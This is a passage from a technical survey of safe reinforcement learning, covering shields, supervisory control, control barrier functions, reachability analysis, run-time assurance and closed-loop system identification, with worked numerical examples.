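| Closed | 1 | 2 to 99 |
| Closed | 0 | 1 to 99 |

If the valve is opened at 93, the level will be at most 95 with two seconds to go, which is in the winning region. If it is opened at 94, the level could be 96 at that point, which is outside that region. The game that Alshiekh and colleagues solved has 602 states, and again only a few are losing.

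In Ramadge and Wonham's theory, the same tank alternates between two kinds of event, commands ("open" or "closed"), which the supervisor can disable, and changes of level, which it cannot. At level 98 the supervisor has to disable "open", because an uncontrollable rise of 2 litres may follow. But if the valve has just opened, the three-second rule also forbids "closed", leaving no command available. In the model the plant has then stopped safely, but a real tank would keep filling.

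The nonblocking requirement eliminates these dead ends. Suppose the designer marks the state in which the tank is half full and the valve is closed and free to move. A state with no permitted command cannot lead to the marked state, so the computation deletes that dead end and every command that might lead to it. In total, it deletes the same nine states as the game, and the supervisor disables the same commands as the shield. The game needs no separate nonblocking requirement to remove dead ends, because it already requires the system to always have a move.

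Shields and supervisors differ in when they can force an action. When the tank is down to its last litre, the shield removes "closed" from the list, so the learner has to open the valve. A supervisor can force the valve open in this example only because nothing else can happen in the model until a command arrives. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, describe a more general solution from 1994, in which certain events can pre-empt the next clock tick. Work on the problem continues, for example in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026).

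Both guarantees depend on the model covering everything the plant can do. If the inflow could reach 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 could take the level to 102. In the shield's game, any behaviour outside the abstraction counts as a win for the system, so the shield offers no protection in that case.

### Learning behind a shield

Supervisory control theory does not cover how the plant chooses among the events the supervisor allows. With a shield, a learner makes that choice, and it can look for the most rewarding option without knowing the rewards in advance. Alshiekh and colleagues show that any learning algorithm that converges on Markov decision processes also converges behind a shield, because the plant and the shield together form such a process. In general, the learner must see the shield's state, such as how long ago the valve moved, and the rule for replacing unsafe actions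 must stay fixed.

The shielding experiments used two grid worlds, a simulated car, an Atari game and the water tank. In the grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured areas in a fixed order without crashing. Only the unshielded learners broke the safety rules. One received a large penalty for unsafe moves and never reached the highest reward, much as fixed penalties had failed in constrained reinforcement learning.

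In the larger grid, the learner found the best path with only one version of the shield. In that version, the learner ranked three actions, the shield carried out the first safe one, and the learner was not punished for the others. When the learner proposed only one action, or was punished for rejected actions, it learned a longer route.

The simulated car, which had to drive round a block, never crashed with a shield but was still crashing at the end of training without one. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing the learner's score. In the water tank, both learning algorithms found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

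The lack of violations follows from the proof if the abstraction is correct, and the abstraction was exact in the grid worlds. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the speed of learning than about safety.

A shield can also prevent a learner from finding the policy that would be best without restrictions. In *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, Chen (2023) studies rules that depend on history. For example, if a robot may not move right twice in a row, it can still try moving right from every square by arriving from another direction. For a known environment without randomness, Chen gives an exact condition for when such a rule keeps the original optimum achievable. The water tank's shield already depends on history, since whether it lets the valve close at level 50 depends on when the valve opened. Chen nevertheless presents this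 dependence as new and describes earlier methods as permanently forbidding an action in a given state.

### Who cited whom

None of the 24 references in the 2017 preprint comes from the supervisory control literature, although its third author, Rüdiger Ehlers, knew that literature well. Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues had linked supervisory control to reactive synthesis in *Bridging the Gap between Supervisory Control and Reactive Synthesis* (2014), presented at a workshop on discrete-event systems, and they supplied the proofs in a 2016 paper. They observed that control engineers and computer scientists had worked on these problems largely separately, and showed how to turn the basic problem of supervisory control into one of reactive synthesis. To do so, they had to extend the usual form of reactive synthesis with an explicit plant and a requirement that the controller be as permissive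 as possible, both of which the shield also has.

For safety rules, then, the shield is the same construction as the supervisor, and its inventors did not cite the earlier work. That makes it a rediscovery by the definition used for the other cases, but ignorance of that work cannot fully explain the omission. Alshiekh and colleagues took the idea of a shield from a 2015 paper on reactive systems that a member of their team, Roderick Bloem, had co-written. Reactive synthesis has its own history, which Ehlers and colleagues trace to a 1957 proposal by Alonzo Church. The team probably cited the tradition they were working in and left out supervisory control.

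Supervisory control researchers also overlooked related work. Raman and colleagues wrote in 2022 that theirs was, as far as they knew, the first work to bridge supervisory control and reinforcement learning. None of their nine references is about shields. Within supervisory control, *Bounded Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning of Supervisors for Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* had already combined the two in 2021, and it cites two older papers by Ushio on learning supervisors by reinforcement. Ramadge and Wonham had noted in 1989 that some of their problems fit into Markov decision theory and can be solved with worst-case dynamic programming. They did not pursue this because they thought it revealed little about the structure of the problems.

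Supervisory control was itself partly a rediscovery. According to Wonham and colleagues, André Arnold and Maurice Nivat had anticipated parts of it in 1980, but neither group learned of the other's work until 1992. Wonham and colleagues also recall that its reception ranged from indifference to hostility. Computer scientists thought the use of automata trivial, while an anonymous reviewer for a leading journal wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering".

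The gap has since narrowed. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review in *Communications of the ACM*, lists supervisory control among the ways to compute a shield, cites Ramadge and Wonham's 1987 paper and says their general framework covers shielding. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026), which places a supervisor between an AI agent's reasoning and its actions, cites both traditions. Discrete-event control now also borrows from reinforcement learning. *Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses a learner to guide the search for a controller.

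### What the older theory had ready

The missing citations made little difference to the basic computation, because reactive synthesis already had an algorithm for it. Supervisory control theory was more useful for tasks that a plant might never finish even if it stayed safe. For example, a shielded drone could obey every safety rule by hovering until its battery ran out. The 2025 review suggests that a shield should keep the drone out of states from which it can no longer reach its destination, which is essentially the nonblocking requirement. The review adds that even then, the drone will arrive only under some assumption about the learner, such as that it keeps trying every permitted action.

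Ramadge and Wonham also recognized that two supervisors that work separately can block each other when combined. Suppose one shield prevents the tank from overflowing and another enforces the three-second rule. At level 98, just after the valve has opened, the first permits only "closed" and the second only "open", so together they permit nothing. Ramadge and Wonham call two specifications *nonconflicting* if every sequence of events that can begin a complete task under each specification can also begin a complete task that both allow. When this holds, a designer can compute the supervisors separately, which takes far less work, and run them together.

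The theory also showed that a least restrictive supervisor may not exist under *partial observation*, when the supervisor cannot observe every event. Suppose a tank has a bypass valve that the supervisor can lock but cannot observe, and opening the main valve is dangerous only when the bypass is open. The supervisor can lock the bypass and let the main valve open, or leave the bypass free and keep the main valve closed. Both choices are safe and neither is more permissive than the other, but allowing everything that either one allows is dangerous. Wonham and colleagues describe how researchers since 1988 have dealt with this problem by imposing stricter conditions, which restore a single best solution but make the supervisor more cautious.

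Similar trouble arises when several supervisors each see and control only part of the plant. If messages between them can arrive late, the general problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. Shield researchers have met the same obstacles, and according to the 2025 review, most verification problems with several agents are also undecidable. The review reports workable shields for several agents and for partly visible environments, though partial visibility makes the shields conservative.

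### Shields with probabilities

The shields described so far block any action that could lead to harm, however unlikely, which might leave a drone in gusty wind with no permitted action. A *probabilistic shield* allows an action if the safest policy from then on would keep the probability of an accident within the next $h$ steps at or below a limit $\varepsilon$. In the review's demonstration, a drone delivered packages among buildings while the wind had a 5% chance of pushing it off course at each step. With limits of 3% and 5%, the drone learned to fly between the buildings, and it learned faster and earned more reward than a drone with no shield. With a limit of zero, it took a long detour around the buildings.

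This rule lets risk accumulate past the limit. Suppose action B causes an accident 10% of the time, action A never does, and the limit is 10% over four steps. The shield allows B at every step because the learner could still choose A from then on. A learner that takes B all four times has an accident with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a budget to prevent this. The shield stores the probability $y$ of a violation that it may still allow. Along with each action, the learner proposes a budget $v(s')$ for every possible next state $s'$, where a state that breaks the specification always costs 1. If the learner does not randomise, the shield accepts the proposal when

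$$\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,v(s') \le y.$$

In the example, the budget starts at 0.1. Taking B uses all of it, $0.1 \times 1$, on the possible accident, so the budget must be zero if no accident happens, and the shield will not allow B again. The maximum covers every set of transition probabilities in $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$, as in a robust Markov decision process, so the shield also works when the true probabilities are unknown.

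The sets $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ come from data. If an action causes no accident in $N$ trials, the upper end of the interval for its risk is

$$1 - (\tau/2)^{1/N},$$

where $\tau$ is the permitted chance that the interval is wrong. With $\tau = 0.05$, 20 clean trials leave a risk of up to 17%, and 100 leave up to 3.6%. With 1,000 such intervals and the same overall confidence, $\tau$ falls to 0.00005, and 100 clean trials leave a risk of up to 10%.

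Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield accepts meets the safety limit, at the confidence level the data support. Under further conditions, the shield also allows every policy that is safe in its learned model, apart from approximation error. They compared this robust shield with one that treated estimated probabilities as exact, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. With few samples, agents using the second shield often earned high rewards but frequently violated the limit. Agents using the robust shield met the limit whenever there was enough data to build it, and their rewards rose with more data. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes and each experiment three random seeds, so the theorem supports the guarantee more than these measurements do.

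The data came from a simulator that allowed any action in any state. On a physical plant, somebody would have to try the same actions, including dangerous ones, before the shield existed. Robust shielding therefore makes a learned model safer to use, but it does not solve the safe exploration problem of how to collect the model's data safely.

Probabilities were not entirely new either, since the 2021 paper on learning supervisors cites several earlier works on probabilistic discrete-event systems. Shields mainly added the combination with a learner. The learner finds good behaviour when the rewards are unknown, and the designer only has to model the part of the plant that matters for safety.

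### Limits of scale

Both theories depend on a list of states, so they face the same exponential growth as dynamic programming. Ten machines with five states each have nearly 10 million joint states. Control engineers responded by splitting supervisors into levels and modules and by storing sets of states as compact formulas. Wonham and colleagues report a supervisor for an MRI scanner's patient support system, modeled with more than 6 billion states. According to the 2025 review, current shielding methods can also handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more. A moving robot with ten continuous variables, each divided into 100 steps, would have $10^{20}$ states. For continuous systems like this, engineers often use other safety filters, such as control barrier functions.

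Industry has been slow to adopt discrete-event supervisors. In 2018 Wonham and colleagues found few realistic applications. They attributed this partly to engineers' inexperience with automata, but more to a lack of industrial-strength software. Shields were first used in computer games and have only recently been applied to robotics and autonomous driving.

A shield also requires information about the plant's current state. In *Seaquest*, the learner received only the screen image, but the shield got the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. A car on a road has no such source of state information. The 2025 review notes that a shield can keep a system out of every state marked as a collision, but it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies the object ahead correctly.

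## Lyapunov functions, reachability and control barrier functions in learned controllers

A shield works from a finite list of states, but a car's speed and its distance from a wall can take any value in a range. For systems like this, control engineers prove safety with a function that assigns a number to every state, so that they only have to check how the number changes over time. Reinforcement learning researchers deliberately adopted three tools of this kind from control theory, mostly in papers from 2017 to 2019, and cited the control literature for them. The hardest part of each method is still finding the right function.

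### Lyapunov functions

A *Lyapunov function* $V$ is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If the controller makes it fall at every step,

$$V(x_{t+1}) < V(x_t),$$

then a plant with continuous dynamics approaches the target, much as a ball in a bowl loses energy until it rests at the bottom. The engineer can therefore prove something about the whole future by checking a single step. For mechanical systems, the energy is often a good candidate for $V$.

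A Lyapunov function may decrease only near the target. For example, if a deviation follows $x_{t+1} = x_t^3/4$ (an invented plant) and $V = x^2$, then $V$ falls whenever $x$ is between $-2$ and 2, except at the target, $x = 0$. A deviation of 1.6 shrinks to 1.02 and then 0.27, but a deviation of 2.4 grows to 3.46 and then 10.3. The states from which the plant returns to the target form the target's *region of attraction*. Engineers estimate this region with the largest set $\{V \le c\}$ on which $V$ always falls, because a plant that starts in such a set cannot leave it.

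Stability is a stricter requirement than safety. To be safe, a drone in a room only has to avoid the walls. If its designer proved this with a Lyapunov function $V$ centred on the middle of the room, the drone could never move to a point where $V$ is higher, even if it were still far from the walls. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call this approach overly restrictive and develop an alternative that concerns only the edge of the safe set and the approach to it.

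### Backward reachable sets

Engineers can also start from the unsafe states and work backwards. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart. The *backward reachable set* contains every state from which the second aircraft could force a violation exactly at the end of a chosen period, whatever the first one did. Safety requires the backward reachable *tube*, which covers violations at any time within that period.

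Let $l(x)$ be the present safety margin, which is negative in unsafe states, and let $M(x,t)$ be the lowest margin from time $t$ to the end of the period $T$ if the controller chooses the best actions $u$ and the disturbance $d$ is the worst possible. For a plant $\dot x = f(x,u,d)$, $M$ solves a form of the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation*,

$$\min\left\{\, l(x) - M,\;\; \frac{\partial M}{\partial t} + \max_u \min_d \nabla M \cdot f(x,u,d) \right\} = 0, \qquad M(x,T) = l(x).$$

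This equation is Bellman's recursion in continuous time, for a game against the disturbance. The first term keeps $M$ from exceeding the present margin, and the second is the rate at which $M$ changes along the plant's path. The tube consists of the states where $M$ is negative.

For a braking car, no computer is necessary. Let $p$ be the distance to a wall, $v$ the speed and $a$ the greatest deceleration. The best action is to brake fully, which takes a distance of $v^2/(2a)$, so over a long enough period

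$$M = p - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 10 m/s with $a = 5$ m/s², the car needs 10 metres to stop. If the wall is 20 metres away, the margin $M$ is 10 metres. If the wall is 8 metres away, $M$ is $-2$ metres and no controller can prevent the crash. If the brakes might deliver only 4 m/s², the worst-case calculation uses that value, and the margin at 20 metres falls to 7.5 metres.

### Control barrier functions

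One way to use this margin is to leave the controller alone until $M$ reaches zero and then brake as hard as possible. A *control barrier function* intervenes earlier and more gently. It is a function $h$ that is non-negative on the safe set, and for which the controller always has some action that satisfies

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer chooses, and $h$ can fall no faster than at the rate $\alpha h$. If the plant starts inside the set, $h$ stays at or above $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$ and so never becomes negative. If noise pushes the plant slightly outside the set, $h$ becomes negative and the same condition forces it to rise again.

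The car's margin can serve as the barrier function, $h = p - v^2/(2a)$. If $u$ is the deceleration, then

$$\dot h = -v + \frac{v u}{a}.$$

At 20 metres and 10 m/s, $h$ is 10. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the condition becomes $-10 + 2u \ge -5$, so the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. The table gives the minimum braking at the same speed for other distances.

| Distance (m) | $h$ (m) | Least deceleration (m/s²) |
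|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | −2.5 (the car may speed up) |
| 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

A safety filter applies this limit to a learned action $u_{\text{learned}}$ and changes the action as little as possible:

$$\min_u \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|u - u_{\text{learned}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x).$$

If the learner outputs a braking rate of 1 m/s² from 20 metres, the filter raises it to 2.5 m/s², but it would leave a rate of 4 m/s² unchanged. For many plants $\dot h$ depends linearly on $u$, so the problem is a quadratic programme, which a computer can solve at every time step.

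Early intervention also gives some protection against a wrong model. Suppose the learner never brakes and a wet road limits the deceleration to 4 m/s². A car that waits until $h = 0$ starts braking at 10 metres and hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. With the barrier filter, the car starts braking at 30 metres and never needs more than 3 m/s², so it does not reach the wall. But if someone switches the filter on when the car is already at 12 metres, the car hits the wall because it needs 12.5 metres to stop, even though $h$ is still positive at that point.

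Control theorists also rediscovered these ideas. Ames and colleagues trace them to Nagumo, who proved in the 1940s that a plant stays in a set if and only if $\dot h \ge 0$ on the set's boundary. Bony and Brezis rediscovered this around 1970, and researchers who verified hybrid systems seem to have done so again in the 2000s. Some later versions required $\dot h \ge 0$ throughout the safe set, which for the car would mean braking fully at any distance from the wall. Relaxing the condition to $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$ removed this unnecessary restriction.

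### Learning with Lyapunov functions

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp et al., 2017) defines safety as staying inside the region of attraction. The algorithm starts with a policy that works close to the target and a rough model of the plant. A Gaussian process estimates the model's errors and the uncertainty of those estimates. For each point on a grid of states, the algorithm computes the highest value that the Lyapunov function $V$ might take after the next step. It certifies a region only if this value is lower than the current value of $V$ at every grid point in the region. An extra margin covers the states between grid points.

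The program then experiments where its predictions are least certain, as long as the next state will stay in the certified region. Each measurement improves the model, which allows a better policy and usually a larger region. This is probing in the sense of dual control, but restricted to the certified region. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) had already shown how to learn such a region from experiments without leaving it.

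Berkenkamp and colleagues used the policy's expected future cost as $V$. If every state away from the target has a positive cost, then without discounting, the future cost falls at each step by the cost of that step. With discounting, it can rise. For example, if the discounted future cost is 10, the present step's cost is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the future cost from the next state is $(10 - 0.5)/0.9$, or about 10.6. The algorithm checks separately that $V$ decreases, so a poor choice of $V$ makes the certified region smaller but does not make it unsafe.

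They tested the method on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The initial model underestimated the mass and ignored friction. After 50 measurements, a small neural network balanced the pendulum over a much larger region than the initial policy could, and the pendulum never fell during learning. The test used error bounds of two standard deviations, which hold for each state separately, but the theorem needs wider bounds that hold for all states at once.

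Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found a new use for Lyapunov functions: keeping an average cost under its limit while a policy is still learning. In a constrained Markov decision process with cost $d(x)$ and limit $d_0$, they look for a function $L$ such that

$$L(x) \ge d(x) + \sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x, \pi)\, L(x') \quad \text{and} \quad L(x_0) \le d_0.$$

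In each state, $L$ must be at least the current cost plus the expected value of $L$ in the next state. If a policy $\pi$ satisfies this condition in every state, its expected total cost is at most $L(x_0)$, which is within the limit. This replaces one constraint on the whole episode with a separate constraint in each state.

The program builds $L$ from a policy that is already safe. Suppose the limit is 5, the safe policy has an expected cost of 2, and an episode lasts 30 steps on average. Spreading the unused 3 units evenly over the episode allows an extra 0.1 per step. In each state, the next policy may raise the expected cost by up to 0.1 over the old policy. The new policy then becomes the starting point for another round. The Lagrangian method, by contrast, guarantees safety only at the end of training.

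The test was to cross a grid of 625 squares with scattered obstacles, where each step onto an obstacle counted as 1 toward the safety limit and 5% of moves went in a random direction. When the program knew the map, one version of the method stayed within the limit at every obstacle density up to 50%, while Lagrangian policies began to exceed it on crowded grids. When the program had to learn from experience, it started from random policies, but once it had found a safe one, all its later policies were safe too. However, the proof covers only exact calculation, and the learning versions estimate $L$ with neural networks.

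Chow and colleagues, all at Google, cited a control textbook for Lyapunov functions and a 2002 paper by Perkins and Barto for the functions' first use in reinforcement learning. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) extends the work to tasks such as robot movement and likewise credits control theory.

### Overriding or correcting a learner

In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) used reachability to protect a real quadrotor while it learned to fly up and down. The learner had control while $M$ was positive. Otherwise, a safety controller applied the action that raised $M$ fastest under the worst disturbance. They computed $M$ in advance for two state variables, altitude and vertical speed, with the floor at 0 and the ceiling at 2.8 metres, and allowed for unexplained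 accelerations of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction.

The learner began in mid-air with all its weights at zero, so the quadrotor dropped. Near the floor the safety controller applied full thrust, and the quadrotor hovered just above the ground. Control then passed back and forth between the two controllers for a while, which slowed the learning because much of the data reflected the safety controller's actions. After about 40 seconds the quadrotor climbed away from the floor under the learner's control, and by 60 seconds it was roughly following its target path, without having crashed at any point.

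This guarantee depends on the assumed bound on the disturbance, so Fisac and colleagues had the quadrotor check the bound in flight by measuring its unexplained acceleration. The safety controller also took over when the bound no longer seemed reliable. In one flight, a model based on 10 seconds of data produced a safe set that was too large, and the check kept the quadrotor away from the floor until a model based on 20 seconds of data replaced it. In another flight, they switched on a fan near the ground. The quadrotor hit the floor repeatedly without the check but avoided the disturbed air with it. The check covers only the current state, because a stronger version that examines a whole boundary of states needs far more computation.

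When a system switches to a safety controller to steer a car around an obstacle, an ordinary learning algorithm still updates the policy that would have hit it. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) avoid this in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* by adding the safety controller's past corrections to the policy, so that learning continues from what the car actually did. A second neural network approximates the sum of these corrections.

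Their filter uses a barrier condition for separate time steps,

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t),$$

with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. It subtracts a multiple of the model's uncertainty from the predicted $h$, which makes it more cautious where data are scarce. If no action satisfies the condition, it chooses the one that comes closest.

Cheng and colleagues tried this on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within one radian of upright, with a model whose mass and length were both 40% too large. Two standard learning algorithms left the safe region by a wide margin during training, but neither did with the filter. By the end of training, the filter no longer had to correct the policy. In a second simulation, the learner controlled the fourth of five cars in a line and had to save fuel while staying at least 2 metres from the others. Almost all runs without the filter had collisions, but there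 were none with it, even though one of the two algorithms never learned to drive efficiently.

### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Aerospace engineers call a similar arrangement *run-time assurance*. An untrusted controller flies the aircraft, a simpler safety controller serves as backup, and a switch selects between them. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) list applications including spacecraft docking, taxiing with a learned controller and formation flight. They count more than 200 papers on the subject since 2020 and name shields and supervisory control among the related ideas.

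Miller and colleagues show that a popular rule for switching to a safety controller can fail. The rule is to simulate the untrusted controller a short way ahead and switch if the simulation ends in an accident. Suppose the braking car travels at 10 m/s under an untrusted controller that never brakes, and the simulation covers the next half second. It predicts no collision until the wall is 5 metres away. The safety controller then needs 10 metres to stop, so the car hits the wall at about 7 m/s.

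The switch has to happen while the safety controller can still recover, and checking this requires simulating the recovery. This rule is safe but can be too cautious. For example, a safety controller that brakes at only 3 m/s² takes over at about 17 metres, even when the untrusted controller was about to brake harder and would have stopped in time. Miller and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning to choose the switching rule, with a reward that also encodes safety. In most of their simulated scenarios, this kept the untrusted controller in control for longer. Their theorem guarantees safety for the optimal switching rule in a model with finitely many states, provided the modified reward is not negative.

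The best-known system in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter. It continuously predicts the path of an automatic roll and pull-up, compares it with a terrain map, and takes control when the manoeuvre would otherwise come too late. The US Air Force has used it since 2014 and credits it with saving several pilots, including at least one who had lost consciousness. This is good evidence that switching control while recovery is still possible works in practice, but weaker evidence for learned controllers, because the untrusted controller is a human pilot and engineers know very well how an F-16 pulls up. A count of rescues also leaves out unnecessary interventions and crashes that the system failed to prevent.

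### Where the safe set comes from

All of these methods need a valid safe set, and the obvious one is often wrong. For the braking car, the obvious choice is $h = p$, which only requires the car to be in front of the wall. A car 1 metre from the wall at 10 m/s satisfies $h \ge 0$ but is certain to crash. The filter also cannot use this $h$ to decide how hard to brake, because $\dot h = -v$ does not contain the braking force. Subtracting the stopping distance $v^2/(2a)$ from $p$ solves both problems, but the designer has to know to include it.

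Cheng and colleagues took the safe set as given, which they list as a significant assumption, and considered only barrier functions that are linear in the state. For the braking car at speeds up to 10 m/s, the least restrictive valid function of the form $p - cv$ is $p - 2v$. At 10 m/s it keeps the car at least 20 metres from the wall, twice the distance it needs to stop.

Reachability can compute the safe set, but usually on a grid of states, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for shields. Engineers have therefore usually computed the set once, in minutes or hours, and stored it. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, compute it much faster. On a single workstation graphics processor, their program solves a three-variable pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds and a four-variable one,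 with nearly a million grid points, in 16 milliseconds. At that speed, a robot could update its safe set many times a second when the wind changes, although it would still need an estimate of the new wind.

Computation time still grows exponentially with the number of variables. With the same 31 grid points per variable and the same time per point, a twelve-variable problem, such as a full model of a quadrotor, would take more than 400 years. Bansal and colleagues describe ways to split a large problem into several small ones, which work when the parts affect each other only weakly. Splitting can cause problems, as in the fan experiment, where Fisac and colleagues had modelled only the quadrotor's vertical motion and left sideways motion to a separate controller. When the fan blew from the side, that controller had to work harder to keep the quadrotor steady, which disturbed the vertical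 motion in a way the two-variable model did not include.

### Learned certificates

For larger problems, researchers train a neural network to estimate $M$. In discrete time and without disturbances, the equation for $M$ is

$$M(x) = \min\left\{\, l(x),\; \max_u M(f(x,u)) \right\},$$

where $f(x,u)$ is now the next state. A learner cannot use this equation directly, because it has too many solutions. If the car is parked 5 metres from the wall, the right answer is $M = 5$, but the equation then says only that $M = \min\{5, M\}$, which is true of every number up to 5. A learner that began with a guess of $-100$ would never correct it.

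According to *λ-Reachability* (2026), which concerns the safety of humanoid robots, Jaime Fisac and others solved this problem in 2019 by borrowing the discount factor from reinforcement learning. With the signs used here, their equation is

$$M(x) = (1-\gamma)\,l(x) + \gamma \min\left\{\, l(x),\; \max_u M(f(x,u)) \right\}.$$

For the parked car, the discounted equation has only one solution, 5, and methods like Q-learning can find it. Discounting is a contribution from reinforcement learning to reachability analysis, which the field had borrowed from control theory. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses the same kind of equation for cars, in place of grid methods.

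The discount can also make the answer wrong. Suppose the margin will stay at 10 for some time and then drop permanently to $-1$, whatever the controller does. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the equation gives $-0.89$ one step before the drop, which correctly marks the state as unsafe. Ten steps before the drop it gives $+0.05$, which wrongly marks the state as safe. A $\gamma$ closer to 1 reduces this error but slows learning. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises earlier discounted methods for changing the meaning of reachability in this way, and proposes an equation that keeps the boundary between safe and unsafe states in the right place. The equation's solutions agreed closely with grid solutions in experiments, but this comparison is possible only for problems small enough to solve on a grid.

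A network trained on the right equation may still not have learned its solution. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that these methods need many samples, which is a problem when the robot can make only a few attempts, and that networks can forget what they learned earlier. Random testing can miss the resulting errors. If an engineer checks 10,000 randomly chosen states and finds no error, up to 3 states in 10,000 could still be wrong at 95% confidence. That rate matters because a filter that acts 20 times a second makes 72,000 decisions an hour. A learner also does not visit states at random. If fast driving earns more reward, training will favour the states where a faulty certificate allows the car to go too fast. Checking every region of the state space, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did for the pendulum, would find such errors, but it needs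 a grid, and the computation required again grows exponentially with the number of variables.

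## Models that change their own data, and identification in closed loop

A learned certificate is only as reliable as the model of the plant behind it. Engineers usually get that model through *system identification*, which means estimating it from the plant's recorded inputs and outputs. This is harder when a controller is running, because the controller determines which inputs are recorded. Control engineers had worked out the main consequences by the 1970s. In 2020, machine learning researchers began to study a similar problem, in which predictions influence the outcomes they predict.

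### How feedback hides a plant

Suppose a plant with output $y$, input $u$ and noise $e$ follows

$$y_{t+1} = a\,y_t + b\,u_t + e_t,$$

and the controller applies $u_t = -k y_t$. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$y_{t+1} = (a - bk)\,y_t + e_t.$$

The data therefore determine $a - bk$, but not $a$ or $b$ separately. With $k = 1$, a plant with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.5$ produces the same data as one with $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0$, where the input has no effect, because $a - bk$ is 0.4 for both. A third plant, with $a = 1.2$ and $b = 0.8$, also fits. An engineer who chose the second model would think the controller useless and might switch it off. If the real plant were the third, its deviations would then grow by 20% at every step.

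More data would not help distinguish the three models, because they all predict the record equally well. The 1977 survey *Identification of processes in closed loop*, by Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, points out that knowing $k$ does not help either. It adds that one cannot tell from the data afterwards whether the experiment was good enough to identify the plant.

Some methods do even worse. A cruise controller opens the throttle when a hill slows the car, so a simple correlation between throttle and speed can make it look as if opening the throttle slows the car. The engineer has then estimated the controller's rule in reverse. Gustavsson and colleagues credit this observation to several earlier researchers, including Hirotugu Akaike and Karl Åström.

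Disconnecting the controller during the experiment would solve the problem, but safety or production requirements often rule this out. In economic and biological systems, the feedback may be part of the system itself.

### Changing the controller or adding a signal

One remedy is to run the plant under two different controllers. If $k$ changes from 1 to 2, the factor $a - bk$ becomes $-0.1$ for the first plant, stays at 0.4 for the second and becomes $-0.4$ for the third. Two measured factors give two equations, which the engineer can solve for $a$ and $b$.

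The other remedy is to add a known random signal $v$ to the input, so that $u_t = -ky_t + v_t$ and

$$y_{t+1} = (a - bk)\,y_t + b\,v_t + e_t.$$

The engineer can now estimate $b$ from the plant's response to $v$. This is probing, as in dual control, and it similarly disturbs the output. If the noise has a variance of 1 and $v$ has a standard deviation of 0.1, the engineer needs about 40,000 measurements to estimate $b$ with a standard error of 0.05. Raising the standard deviation of $v$ to 0.5 cuts this to 1,600, but in the first plant it also raises the variance of the output by about 6%.

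Gustavsson and colleagues prove how much of either remedy is enough for a linear plant with a delay somewhere in the loop. If there are as many independent extra signals as inputs, any linear feedback will do. Without extra signals, a plant with $n_u$ inputs and $n_y$ outputs needs at least

$$1 + \frac{n_u}{n_y}$$

suitably different controllers. That means two for a plant with one input and one output, and three for a plant with two inputs and one output.

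A single controller can sometimes be enough if it responds late. If it applies $u_t = -ky_{t-1}$, then

$$y_{t+1} = a\,y_t - bk\,y_{t-1} + e_t,$$

and the data show $a$ and $bk$ separately. But the engineer has to know in advance that the plant itself does not respond to $y_{t-1}$. Otherwise the second coefficient could come from either the plant or the controller.

The survey reports two experiments on real equipment. In the first, a fully loaded supertanker sailed for 78 minutes in open loop, then for 59 minutes under a proportional controller with an extra rudder signal. The variance of its heading was only about a quarter as large in the closed-loop run, but the models from the two runs were comparably accurate. The second experiment used a metal ball on a tilting bar. The ball would quickly have rolled off without feedback, so an open-loop experiment was impossible. With a simple controller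 and a changing target position, 20 seconds of data gave a good model of the ball's motion, except at very low frequencies.

Feedback can even improve the data when the output may vary only within a fixed limit, because a good controller suppresses the variation caused by noise and leaves more room for an informative signal. In a simple case that Gustavsson and colleagues solved exactly, the best experiment added white noise to the controller that keeps the output steadiest, and open-loop experiments generally could not match it. However, designing that controller requires almost the same knowledge of the plant that the experiment is supposed to provide.

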